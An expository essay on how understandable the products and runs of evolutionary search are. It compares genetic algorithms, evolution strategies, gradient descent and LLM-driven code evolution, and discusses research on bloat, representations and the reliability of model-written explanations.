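Many evolved products are formulas, sets of rules or program trees, which anyone can read. Each symbol has a known meaning, and each branch of a tree affects the result only through the value it passes upwards. Zhou and colleagues describe a growing consensus that models should be built to be interpretable from the start, because an explanation added later is usually an approximation and can misrepresent the model.

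Larger evolved designs are harder to understand, as longer runs are. A person can follow a decision tree with five questions but not one with 5,000. Zhou and colleagues note that every problem needs a solution of some minimum complexity to reach a given accuracy. If the search has returned a huge formula where a simple one would do, the user needs to find the simple one. If the problem requires a huge formula, the user must accept either a less accurate solution or a partial explanation. In practice, users often can't tell which case they are in.

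### Why evolved programs grow

Genetic programming very often returns programs that are longer than necessary. Researchers call this bloat, and *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes the usual definition, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Much of the extra code consists of introns, which have no effect on what the program does. An intron might be a long calculation that the program then multiplies by zero, or instructions that run only if 1 equals 2.

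Selection helps cause this growth. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites Walter Tackett's 1994 findings that programs grow in proportion to the strength of selection and don't bloat when the algorithm ignores fitness. An old theory, which *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces to Andrew Singleton, is that introns protect useful code from crossover. Suppose only ten of a tree's nodes are useful, crossover cuts at a random node, and any cut among those ten ruins the child. Half the children escape damage if the tree has 20 nodes, and 90 percent do if it has 100 nodes with the same ten useful ones. The longer program therefore leaves more good descendants, although it is no better at the task.

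*Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* describes two further explanations for why evolved programs grow. The first is that any behaviour has a shortest program but no longest one, so far more long programs than short ones produce it. The second is that crossover produces children that are on average as large as their parents, but the small ones tend to score badly. When selection removes them, the average size rises.

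Introns can be deleted, but the timing matters. The same paper reports earlier evidence that pruning them in every generation made the search considerably worse. *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* (2019) also warns that early removal can do harm, and mentions cleaning up at the end as an alternative. Waiting until the end has no drawback for somebody who only wants to read the product. Many programs also limit the size of trees or prefer the smaller of two equally good candidates. Strict limits can reduce variety or throw away useful code, so they may make the product easier to read but worse at its job.

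### Explaining a rule with a language model

Even a rule without introns can be hard to put into words. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) evolve rules for choosing which machine does what next in a simulated factory where jobs keep arriving. Before the run, a language model, ChatGPT 4.0, analyses good existing rules and writes new ones for the first population. After the run, it translates the winning rule into plain language.

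The rules performed fairly well. In six tests with a single goal, starting from the model's population gave significantly better results than a random start in three and made no significant difference in the others. These tests did not measure whether the explanations are right, and Xu and colleagues did not try the explanations on factory staff or count the errors in them. Their method may make explanation harder, since the model's rules for the first population tended to be longer than random ones.

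One of their printed examples shows why errors matter. In ordinary notation, and after removing one redundant term, the rule is

max(T, P) × [min(max(R, N + T), max(T, P)) + Q + T] × max(min(max(q, T), Q), P)

T is the job's transport time, P is the processing time of the current operation, and N is the median processing time of the next operation. R is the number of operations the job has left, Q is the amount of work waiting at the machine, and q is the number of operations waiting there. According to the model's explanation, this rule chooses machines "using slack and transport times". Slack is the time a job has to spare before its due date. The formula contains neither slack nor a due date, so the part of the explanation about slack is false.

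A patient reader can do better without help by working out how each quantity affects the result. None of the six quantities can be negative, and the formula only adds them, multiplies them and takes the larger or smaller of two, so raising any of them can raise the result but never lower it. Broadly, the rule gives a high number to an option that involves a long trip, slow processing or a busy machine.

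The reader can use facts about the factory to simplify the rule further. Jobs there have at most ten operations. Given the stated speeds and distances, an operation takes at least 6.7 units of time and a trip at least 7. Whenever a job has to travel, N + T is therefore larger than R, and R makes no difference. After the last operation there is no N, but then R is tiny and T alone exceeds it. Deleting R would shorten the rule without changing those decisions. This simplification relies on the test conditions, so the shortened rule could behave differently from the original in a factory where jobs have 30 operations.

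Another example from the same output contains the expression NIQ − NIQ, which is always zero (NIQ is the number of operations in the queue). The model's explanation omits this and describes the rule as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work. Such expressions also distort simpler kinds of explanation, such as Xu and colleagues' count of how often each quantity appears in the rules. NIQ − NIQ adds two to the count for NIQ, even though its value doesn't depend on the queue.

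Two bad explanations are too few to estimate an error rate, and ChatGPT 4.0 is an old model. Newer models might well avoid both mistakes. Users don't have to take a model's explanation on trust, because a computer can check many of its claims if the rule is readable. For example, a program can check a claim about slack by varying the jobs' due dates, just as an auditor could vary a mortgage applicant's address.

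### What makes a product explainable

The factory rule and the tone discriminator differ mostly because one is a formula and the other is a physical circuit. An analyst can delete a branch of a formula that is always multiplied by zero and know that nothing else will change. On Thompson's chip, cells affected their neighbours physically even when the circuit diagram showed no path from them to the output. A complete diagram of such a circuit therefore does not fully describe the physical device. An exact copy of the design may work differently, which also makes simulation and rebuilding much less useful to the analyst.

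The encoding determines what the parts of a design mean and how they can combine. A factory manager can understand "transport time" but can't interpret the 1,204th bit of a genotype until somebody has worked out what it controls. An encoding can also rule out feedback loops or allow only trees of a limited size. But a program in a readable encoding can still be very long, with every part interacting, and may be no easier to understand than a small circuit.

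The tests used for scoring also affect how well a design can be explained. If every candidate is tested on the same chip, the scoring doesn't penalize solutions that rely on that chip's peculiarities. Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that passed might still have no modules, but it would have to depend on properties that all the chips share, which engineers are much more likely to know about and include in a simulation.

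All these restrictions can make the evolved design worse. Thompson's circuit was probably much smaller than anything an engineer would have designed for the same task with the same resources, partly because the search could use effects that a designer would have excluded. For a bank deciding on mortgages, being able to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected would matter far more than saving a few cells. The bank could restrict one search to short decision trees, run another without that restriction, and measure how much less accurate the short trees are.

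## Are genetic algorithms harder to understand than other learning methods?

An evolved circuit can baffle the people who study it, but so can a large neural network trained without evolution. Engineers train nearly all such networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. To find out whether evolution is harder to understand, we have to compare how the two methods search and, separately, what they produce. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not make these comparisons.

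The table also includes two methods related to the genetic algorithm. An evolution strategy averages many random changes into a single step, and an estimation-of-distribution algorithm draws new candidates from a statistical model of the good earlier ones.

| Method | Algorithm | Run | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | A few simple rules | Random changes, kept or lost with the whole candidate | Anything that fits in a genotype |
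| Evolution strategy | One short formula | Random changes, averaged | A list of numbers, such as a network's weights |
| Gradient descent | One short formula, plus calculus | A slope for every parameter at every step | A neural network's weights |
| Estimation-of-distribution algorithm | Simple rules, plus a way to fit a model | One statistical model per generation | A solution and a model |
| Standard tree-building | A rule for choosing the next question | Each question best separates the remaining cases | A decision tree |
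| Learning a Bayesian network | Statistical tests or scores for possible arrows | A statistical reason for each arrow | A diagram with tables of probabilities |

Genetic algorithms require less mathematics to understand (second column) than gradient descent, which requires calculus, or learning a Bayesian network, which requires a fair amount of statistics. The methods differ more in how hard their runs are to understand.

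### One step on a simple function

Suppose we want to minimise f(x, y) = x² + 10y², starting from (1, 1), where f is 11. The gradient is (2x, 20y), which is (2, 20) at this point. Reducing x or y slightly therefore lowers f, and a small change in y affects f ten times as much as the same change in x. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent subtracts 0.1 from x and 1 from y, which takes it to (0.9, 0), where f is 0.81.

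A genetic algorithm does not use slopes. It might mutate (1, 1), which scores 11, into (0.9, 1.1), which scores 0.81 + 12.1 = 12.91. If a child has to beat its parent to survive, the algorithm rejects this one, including its improved x. The change in x lowered the score by 0.19 and the change in y raised it by 2.10, but selection uses only the total. The opposite mistake, hitchhiking, can happen just as easily, even with only two genes. A child at (1.1, 0.9) scores 9.31 and survives with a worse x than its parent.

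So gradient descent, unlike a genetic algorithm, provides a reason for each change to each parameter, but that reason holds only close to the current point. With a step size of 0.15, the same gradient leads to (0.7, −2), where f is 40.49. At (1, 0), the slope for y is zero, which makes y look unimportant, but moving y by 1 in either direction would add 10 to f.

There are also too many reasons to follow. A network with seven billion parameters has seven billion slopes at every step. Each slope has a clear meaning, but nobody can learn from such a list what the network is learning to do, any more than they could from 500 million mutation draws.

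### Between mutation and gradient

Early evolution strategies let a parent compete with its mutated child. The modern version has no such contest. It makes n children by adding random noise to the parameters, scores them all and calculates

(1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σε_i) ε_i

Here θ is the current list of parameters, ε_i is the random direction of child i, σ sets how far the children are from the parent, and F is the score. The formula multiplies each child's direction by that child's score and adds up the results.

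Take four children of (1, 1) with σ = 0.1:

| Child | Direction ε | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | (1, 1) | 13.31 |
| (0.9, 1.1) | (−1, 1) | 12.91 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | (1, −1) | 9.31 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (−1, −1) | 8.91 |

For x, the estimate is (13.31 − 12.91 + 9.31 − 8.91)/0.4 = 2. For y, it is (13.31 + 12.91 − 9.31 − 8.91)/0.4 = 20. This gives the exact gradient without calculating a slope. The child that the genetic algorithm rejected contributes as much information as the others.

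These four directions balance exactly, which random ones rarely do. Without the last child, the estimate would be about (32, 56). Practical programs reduce the error by first subtracting the average score, which gives about (−7, 17). That is much better for y but has the wrong sign for x. Like a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy makes random changes and gets one score per candidate. It also produces a slope for each parameter, as gradient descent does, but its slopes are noisy estimates.

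Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that the formula equals, on average, the gradient of a smoothed version of F, in which each point has the average score of the points around it. For x² + 10y², smoothing adds the same constant everywhere, so the slopes don't change. Smoothing also gives slopes to functions with sudden jumps, such as a test that an answer either passes or fails.

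An evolution strategy can make progress even when every child is worse than the parent. Suppose the search has reached (0.1, 0), where f is 0.01, and tries the same four directions. The two children with x = 0.2 have an f of 0.14, and the two with x = 0 have an f of 0.10. All four are worse than the parent because y moved away from zero, so a search that keeps only improvements would reject them. But the children with the better x are less bad, and the formula uses this difference to find the correct gradient, (0.2, 0). Subtracting 0.05 times this gradient from the current point lowers f to 0.0081.

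In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with seven billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 children per step. Partway through, the share of children that beat their parent fell to zero, but the parent kept improving. Smaller perturbations produced some better children but slower progress. Moving only towards the best of the 30 children also worked less well than averaging them all. In such a run, there is no ancestor with a lucky mutation to find.

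### Large models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters in this way. One task was Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with three billion parameters improved from 10 percent correct to 60.5 percent. Gradient-based reinforcement learning reached at most 32.5 percent, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned its settings separately for each model. Their method used only 30 children per step, while earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

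Larger populations make it possible to train a model from random weights. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) found a way to compute the perturbations with much less computation, and trained a small language model from random weights with up to 1,048,576 children per step. The model uses only whole numbers, which makes ordinary gradient training difficult. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a network trained by gradient descent. The two networks had different designs, so this doesn't show which training method is better. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, have since tested a variant of the method on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

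To save memory, Qiu and colleagues' program stores the seed of each child's random noise instead of the noise. A complete record of a 500-step run would consist of 15,000 seeds and 15,000 scores, and anyone with the original model and program could rebuild every child from it. Few searches of this size could be recorded so compactly. But because almost everything in the record is noise, it explains very little by itself.

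Dailey and colleagues' analysis shows how much. In the simplest version of their model, the part of a step that follows the gradient has length α, the step size, and the random part has length

α · √((d − 1)/N)

for d parameters and N children. With seven billion parameters and 30 children, the random part is about 15,000 times as long. The search still works because most directions in so large a space hardly affect the task.

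This noise remains in the trained model. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned the same language model with an evolution strategy and with GRPO, a gradient-based method that makes a model's better answers more likely. The two versions were about equally accurate, but the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far, and much of that movement behaved like a random walk. GRPO left about 88 percent of the weights practically unchanged, compared with less than 4 percent for the evolution strategy. Working out what fine-tuning had done to the model would therefore be much harder with the evolved version.

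It may be possible to discard most of the weight changes that an evolution strategy makes. Ba and colleagues found that the improvement came from the small share of weights that had changed most, and that keeping only those changes preserved performance. Researchers disagree about the side effects of the rest. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models lose earlier abilities, while Ba and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to small training sets in those experiments. In Hoy and colleagues' tests, accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent after four rounds of training with the evolution strategy, but rose slightly with GRPO.

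An evolution strategy that starts from a pretrained model adjusts a network that was already very hard to understand. Most of what the model can do still comes from its original training by gradient descent. *Neural Thickets* (2026) shows that among a reasonable number of purely random changes to a pretrained model, some substantially improve it on tasks such as reasoning and programming.

### Searches that write down a model

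Estimation-of-distribution algorithms keep the population and selection but replace crossover and mutation. In each generation, the program chooses the better candidates, fits a probability model to them and draws new candidates from the model. *Combinatorial Optimization by Learning and Simulation of Bayesian Networks* (2013) traces these methods to the failures of ordinary crossover on deceptive problems such as Trap5.

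The simplest model records how often each gene is a 1 among the selected candidates. It is easy to read, but it leaves out connections between genes. In the two-gene problem from earlier, suppose half of the selected candidates are 00 and half are 11. Each gene is then a 1 half the time, so the model produces all four genotypes equally often, including 01 and 10, which selection had removed. *Effective linkage learning using low-order statistics and clustering* (2007) notes that algorithms with such models behave much like a genetic algorithm with uniform crossover.

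A Bayesian network can store a connection between two genes as an arrow in its diagram, with a table of probabilities for each gene. If the first gene is 1 with probability 0.5 and the second always has the same value, a single arrow from the first to the second is enough, and the model produces only 00 and 11. A genetic algorithm's population may contain the same pattern, but a researcher has to analyse the population afterwards to find it.

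*Gray-box optimization and factorized distribution algorithms* (2017) says that the learned model can be as valuable as the best solution in some applications. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Models in Hierarchical BOA*, Hauschild, Pelikan and colleagues (2009) examined such models in an algorithm that learns Bayesian networks, using four classes of test problems. They found that the networks closely matched the structure of the problems and changed little from one generation to the next.

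Reading the Bayesian network is better than explaining a genetic algorithm's run with a surrogate, because the network itself produced the next candidates. It can still mislead people about the problem, since hitchhiking also makes genes correlate. The arrows don't show causes either, since an arrow from the second gene to the first would have described the same candidates equally well.

The model stops being helpful when too many genes depend on one another. A gene with arrows from k other genes can need 2^k probabilities, one for each combination of those genes' values. On a 100-bit Trap5 problem, linking all the bits within each block takes 31 probabilities per block, or 620 in total, but the diagram is still easy to read because it shows 20 separate clusters. If one gene depends on 20 others, its table alone has more than a million entries. *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*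 (2018) warns that a model can grow exponentially even when the program breaks it into smaller parts. Limiting the number of arrows keeps the model readable but leaves out some of the interactions.

Bayesian networks do not involve evolution, but their reasoning is also hard to follow. A network's diagram does not make that reasoning clear on its own, so *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) proposes a way to put it into words and evaluates the method in medicine.

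### The same pictures from two searches

An evolved circuit and a trained language model differ both in what they are and in the search that produced them, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of these differences. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) came much closer to isolating the effect of the search in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which compares networks that draw the same pictures but were produced by different kinds of search.

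The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The program then made the next 15 by mutation, with crossover if there were several parents. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. There was no target, so someone who started with a picture of an egg could end up with a picture of a teapot.

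A small neural network drew each picture by taking the coordinates of each point and its distance from the centre, and returning a colour. A researcher can also plot any neuron's activity at every point as a picture, and so see what that neuron contributes for every possible input, which nobody could do for a language model.

Kumar and colleagues chose pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, each drawn by an evolved network. They converted each network into an equivalent one with regular layers, gave a copy of this structure random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. Training took 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 points. The copies' pictures were practically identical to the originals.

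The two networks look completely different inside. In the evolved skull network, the left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull are pieced together differently, and the symmetry appears only in the last layer.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. A weight in the apple network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, varying a weight usually distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Even a weight that changed the size of the apple also altered its stem. Kumar and colleagues printed the most favorable examples from both kinds of network, and also published all the others.

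They call the trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because several disconnected pieces of the network do a job that one piece could do, such as drawing the two sides of a symmetrical skull. It is entangled because things that should vary separately, such as the apple's size and its stem, affect each other. The evolved networks came close to a "unified factored representation", in which each idea has one piece of its own and independent ideas don't affect each other.

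Kumar and colleagues changed many weights together in random directions to test whether the trained networks might be just as orderly, but with each feature spread over a combination of weights. The evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's still lost its structure.

This is the opposite of what people who distrust evolved products would expect, but the evidence comes from three pictures in a toy domain. People also selected the pictures, and people like symmetry. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later features built on that symmetry. The trained network had the finished picture as its target from the start. The comparison therefore varies how changes are made, who or what judges them, and whether there is a target, all at once.

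Kumar and colleagues say they are not arguing that Picbreeder's search is superior. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that counts against giving evolution the credit. The experiment ran Picbreeder's evolutionary method without people, using Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals.

### Later replies

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They slightly changed each nonzero weight and asked an AI model that can interpret images whether the picture still showed the same object. The table gives the share of weights for which the answer was yes.

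| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved on Picbreeder | 63% | 86% | 57% |
| Best trained network, after removing neurons that duplicate others | 18% | 28% | 24% |
| Trained networks after three standard pruning methods | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measure is rough, since a weight that does almost nothing would also pass the test. But the gap is large, and it narrows when the network's structure changes. The number of layers that gave Do and colleagues the best results differed from picture to picture. When they kept an evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the rest from random values, part of the organisation came back. So some of the evolved networks' clarity comes from their wiring, which evolution built up gradually and ordinary gradient descent does not change.

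In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept the network's structure but changed the training objective for gradient descent. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the original comparison. They added a second network that compresses each neuron's pattern into two numbers and then rebuilds it. Training penalised the first network for patterns that the second rebuilt badly, which favoured regular patterns over messy ones. The resulting butterfly networks had clearly more regular and symmetrical neurons than ordinary trained ones, though they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The method didn't work every time, and the results depended on the random seed, but it shows that gradient descent doesn't have to produce a patchwork.

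It is still unclear what role people played in Picbreeder. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilds it with AI models choosing the pictures, but aimed to recreate the original experiment's conditions, not the quality of its networks.

### How much comes from the method

Randomness doesn't explain why genetic algorithms have a worse reputation than gradient descent. Gradient training usually starts from random weights and takes its examples in random order, and its results can depend heavily on both. In one experiment, Sheppard and colleagues trained eight networks on a type of division problem with identical settings and different seeds, and only one learned to solve new problems reliably within four million steps. Qiu and colleagues found that their evolution strategy gave more consistent results from run to run than gradient-based reinforcement learning.

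The choice of learning method matters most for understanding a run. In gradient descent, every change has a local reason, which is the slope of the error at that point. An estimation-of-distribution algorithm builds a model of which candidates tend to score well. A genetic algorithm leaves candidates, scores and family trees, and people have to work out the reasons from those. This is a disadvantage in a short run with a few parameters, but it matters less in a run with billions of parameters, because nobody can follow that many slopes either.

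How easy a finished product is to understand usually depends more on the kind of model and its size than on the search that found it, as the case of decision trees showed. A network with billions of weights is hard to read however it was trained. Genetic algorithms can produce some unusually obscure products, such as Thompson's circuit, because they can search through designs that have no gradient to follow. But they can also search through short formulas, which ordinary gradient descent can't do directly.

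Even among networks of the same kind, the search method can make the result easier or harder to understand. Picbreeder's networks were more orderly than the trained copies, but in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the evolution strategy's useful changes were hard to distinguish from noise. A cleaner test would be to evolve and train networks with the same wiring towards the same fixed picture, without human involvement, and score both with Do and colleagues' measure. Woolley and Stanley's bloated networks suggest that evolution would then lose much of its advantage.

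## Does mutation by language models make the search readable?

In a newer kind of evolutionary search, the candidates are computer programs and a language model writes the mutations and crossovers. Every change seems to come with a reason, whereas people often complain that genetic algorithms make changes without one.

### How the search works

Google DeepMind established the method with FunSearch in 2024 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. According to *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), FunSearch found new mathematical constructions and a new rule for packing items into bins, and AlphaEvolve extended the approach to other algorithms and to computer systems.

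These systems choose parents and score programs much as any genetic algorithm does, and many divide the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. The new part is how they make children, which Liang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *EvoMaestro*. For a mutation, a language model reads one parent's code and proposes a change to it. For a crossover, it reads two or more programs and combines their ideas instead of cutting the code at random.

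Bin packing shows the difference. Suppose items with sizes from 20 to 100 arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin that holds 150. The program gives every bin with enough room a score, and the item goes into the bin with the highest. A standard rule called Best Fit uses

score = item size − free space

which picks the fullest bin that still has room. Classical mutation might change the minus to a plus, and the rule would then pick the emptiest bin. A language model might instead subtract 30 points whenever the item would leave a gap of 1 to 19, and add the comment that no item is small enough to fill such a gap.

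For an item of size 50, a bin with 60 free scores −10 under Best Fit and a bin with 75 free scores −25, so the item goes in the first bin. With the penalty, the first bin scores −40, so the item goes in the second. The comment is true, and anyone can see how it relates to the code. But the comment doesn't show that the new rule uses fewer bins, because the next item might be of size 75, which would have fitted the second bin exactly.

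The later systems differ mostly in how they choose parents and what they put in the prompt. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, keeps the best program of each kind and adds some to the prompt as inspiration. ShinkaEvolve rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which of several language models to call. GEPA, which people mostly use to evolve written instructions for a language model, tests an instruction on a few examples and has a model revise it based on what went wrong.

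### The case for readability

The trace of an ordinary genetic algorithm may record only that a mutation changed the 1,204th bit from 0 to 1. The trace of a program search contains lines of code with meaningful names, and often a sentence explaining the purpose of the edit. Liang and colleagues call each such edit "deliberate and semantically meaningful".

Some systems also write the history of a run automatically. In *GigaEvo* (Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares each program with its parent and explains how the code and the score changed. One explanation attributes a 0.19 rise in score to a clearer description of the output format. The system passes these explanations to the model that writes the next mutations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining*, evolve formulas that predict share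 prices and keep running notes on each family of formulas. When a child scores noticeably better or worse than its parent, a language model strengthens or weakens the advice in the notes.

This automated lineage analysis produces the kind of narrative explanation that Wolfram saw no reason to expect from evolution. But each explanation is based on a single comparison between parent and child. If the edit changed two things, or if the score varies from one test to the next, the model's explanation of the difference is a guess.

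### What 121 runs contain

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each, containing 10,672 different programs. The runs used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX, which changes its own search strategy during a run. Five language models wrote the edits. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and ten came from programming contests.

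The EvoTrace dataset stores every program in full, with its parents, prompts and scores. Its companion software, EvoReplay, lets researchers go back to a point in a run, change something and test what happens.

The median path from a run's starting program to its final best one had six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, so a programmer could read every edit along it. Most of the other iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. The path can leave out an influence, because the model may have taken an idea from an inspiration program that doesn't count as a parent. A researcher can check for this in the stored prompts.

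Pelleriti and colleagues sorted all the edits into nine types, with a language model as the judge. A person who labelled 200 of the edits independently chose exactly the same labels 74.5 percent of the time. The most common type was changing a constant, such as the 30 in the bin-packing penalty. The types most likely to raise the score were rarer:

| Type of edit | Number | Odds ratio for a higher score |
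|---|---|---|
| Using an outside software library | 104 | 3.58 |
| Making the program more efficient | 464 | 1.61 |
| Changing the program's architecture | 1,075 | 1.55 |

If 20 percent of other edits raised the score, an odds ratio of 1.55 would mean that about 28 percent of architectural changes did. The figure for outside libraries is the least reliable, because that was the only type of edit on which the judge and the person didn't agree well. About two thirds of the edits had more than one label, so when an edit changed the architecture and raised the score, the improvement may have come from a new constant.

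In the median run, about 30 percent of the lines that an edit added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, typically about five iterations earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. An edit that raises the score may therefore only have repaired earlier damage, and a written reason that presents it as a new idea would be misleading. Reversals also happen in ordinary genetic algorithms, where every second flip of the same bit restores an old value. Identical text doesn't always mean a repeated idea, because programs reuse many common lines.

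Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and sent each moment's prompt to a language model ten more times. The replays almost never produced the same program, but the median replay reached 0.76 of the original score. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program isn't. If so, the gain comes largely from what the prompt contained, and the edit was only one of many the model could have made in response.

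That conclusion is too strong, because a replay that reaches 0.76 of the original score may have recovered much less of the gain. If the parent scored 0.70 and the new program 1.00, a replay that scores 0.76 has recovered only a fifth of the improvement. In one example, which they label "parent-revert", the replays reached 0.96 of the original score, apparently by going back to something much like the parent. To find out how much of a breakthrough was luck, they would first have to subtract the parent's score from both scores.

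The last experiment separates a program's structure from its constants. In the bin-packing rule, the penalty for small gaps is structure and the 30 is a constant. The constant matters, since with a penalty of 10 the first bin would still win. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs, had a language model pick out the constants worth adjusting (usually about six), and tuned them with a standard statistical method that tried 24 settings. They define the tuning gap as

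best score of the whole run − best score from tuning one earlier program

A large positive gap would suggest that the later part of the run found better structures. But in 13 of 15 cases on the mathematical tasks, tuning did at least as well as the whole run, so the gap was zero or negative. In the most extreme case, a problem about spreading points inside a triangle, the run reached 0.521 and tuning reached 0.886, a gap of −0.365.

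This means that a higher final score is poor evidence that the search kept producing new ideas. The later edits may still have done more than adjust constants, since a new structure can reach the same score as tuning. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs it was applied to, left eight unchanged and made six worse.

A program's score can also rise because it overfits the public tests. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on the organisers' private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

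### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Hitchhiking happens in program search too, because language models often make several changes in one edit. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) points out that existing methods accept or reject the good and bad changes in an edit together.

*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) measured the separate effect of each edit made by two automatic optimisers, which had improved a navigation program's success rate by 5.6 and 6.6 percentage points. When added alone to the original program, one edit from each optimiser accounted for most or all of the gain (5.7 and 5.2 points), while the others changed the success rate by between −3.6 and +0.3 points. The optimisers' own method of assigning credit had not distinguished these two edits from the rest.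 Testing edits one at a time can miss changes that work only together, like the destructive mutation that the Avida program needed for EQU, but here the single edits left little of the gain for interactions to explain.

The most direct test of stated reasons uses Contexto, a game in which a player guesses a hidden word and each guess is ranked by how similar its use is to the target's. The target itself has rank 1. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, had language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play it by evolutionary search. With each proposal, the model estimated its chance of reaching the top 100 and gave a reason for its words. In one case, the hidden word was "fever" and the model estimated an 80 percent chance, but its best word ranked 5,053rd.

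Over 12,249 such reports, the models running the evolutionary search were overconfident by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. But the model with the worst estimates was the best at distinguishing its stronger proposals from its weaker ones, so its confidence was still somewhat informative.

The model's stated reasons did worse. The model wrote each reason after the words it was meant to explain, so the reason could not have produced them. It could still affect the next generation, because mutation prompts included the parent's reason. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 mutations with the real reason, an unrelated one, meaningless filler or no reason, and detected no difference in the words proposed or their ranks. They could rule out a benefit of more than about 250 ranks. A difference of 250 ranks is small in a game where guesses ranked as low as 79,552nd, but it would matter a lot to a search already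 close to the target.

Selection didn't make the reports more accurate either. Parents that survived were no better at estimating their chances than those that didn't, and accurate parents didn't have more accurate children. One would expect this when the fitness function scores only the guess.

Editing code is very different from playing a word game, and larger models may judge their own proposals better. A model that writes its reasoning before an edit might also make more use of that reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' search for formulas, the notes on each family seemed to help, perhaps because they drew on the scores of many children. But notes can help a search without being true. No experiment described here takes a large sample of code edits and checks whether the part that the model identified as the improvement was the part that raised the score. Such an experiment would be simple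 to run. The model would name that part before the evaluation, and the researchers would then undo each part of the edit in turn.

Some newer systems let the model run tests before it submits a program. In AgenticEvolve, built by Peng and colleagues, a language-model agent can write and run up to ten experiments before each submission. For bin packing, it could generate its own items and count how often bins end up with gaps too small to fill. Peng and colleagues compared the system with an otherwise identical version without experiments. On bin packing and factory scheduling, the programs were better on average with experiments, for each of three language models.

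An experiment gives a reader firmer evidence than a stated reason, because anyone with the script can rerun it. But experiments also make the record longer. When the agent's conversation grows too long, the agent replaces it with its own summary, so later decisions may depend on mistakes in that summary.

### What the parents contribute

All this assumes that a program is good because of what it inherited from its ancestors. A language model can also write a good program from scratch, and then the family tree explains very little about why the program is good.

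In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a code evolution system, on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The simpler one samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other shows the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so these counts could easily change. But on ten programming problems, where each method generated 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

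The prompt and the way people set up the problem greatly affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes the best known result and suggests, among other things, placing larger circles in the middle. The system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. On another problem, every method had improved a known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Explaining these results from the lineage alone would miss what people contributed before the run began.

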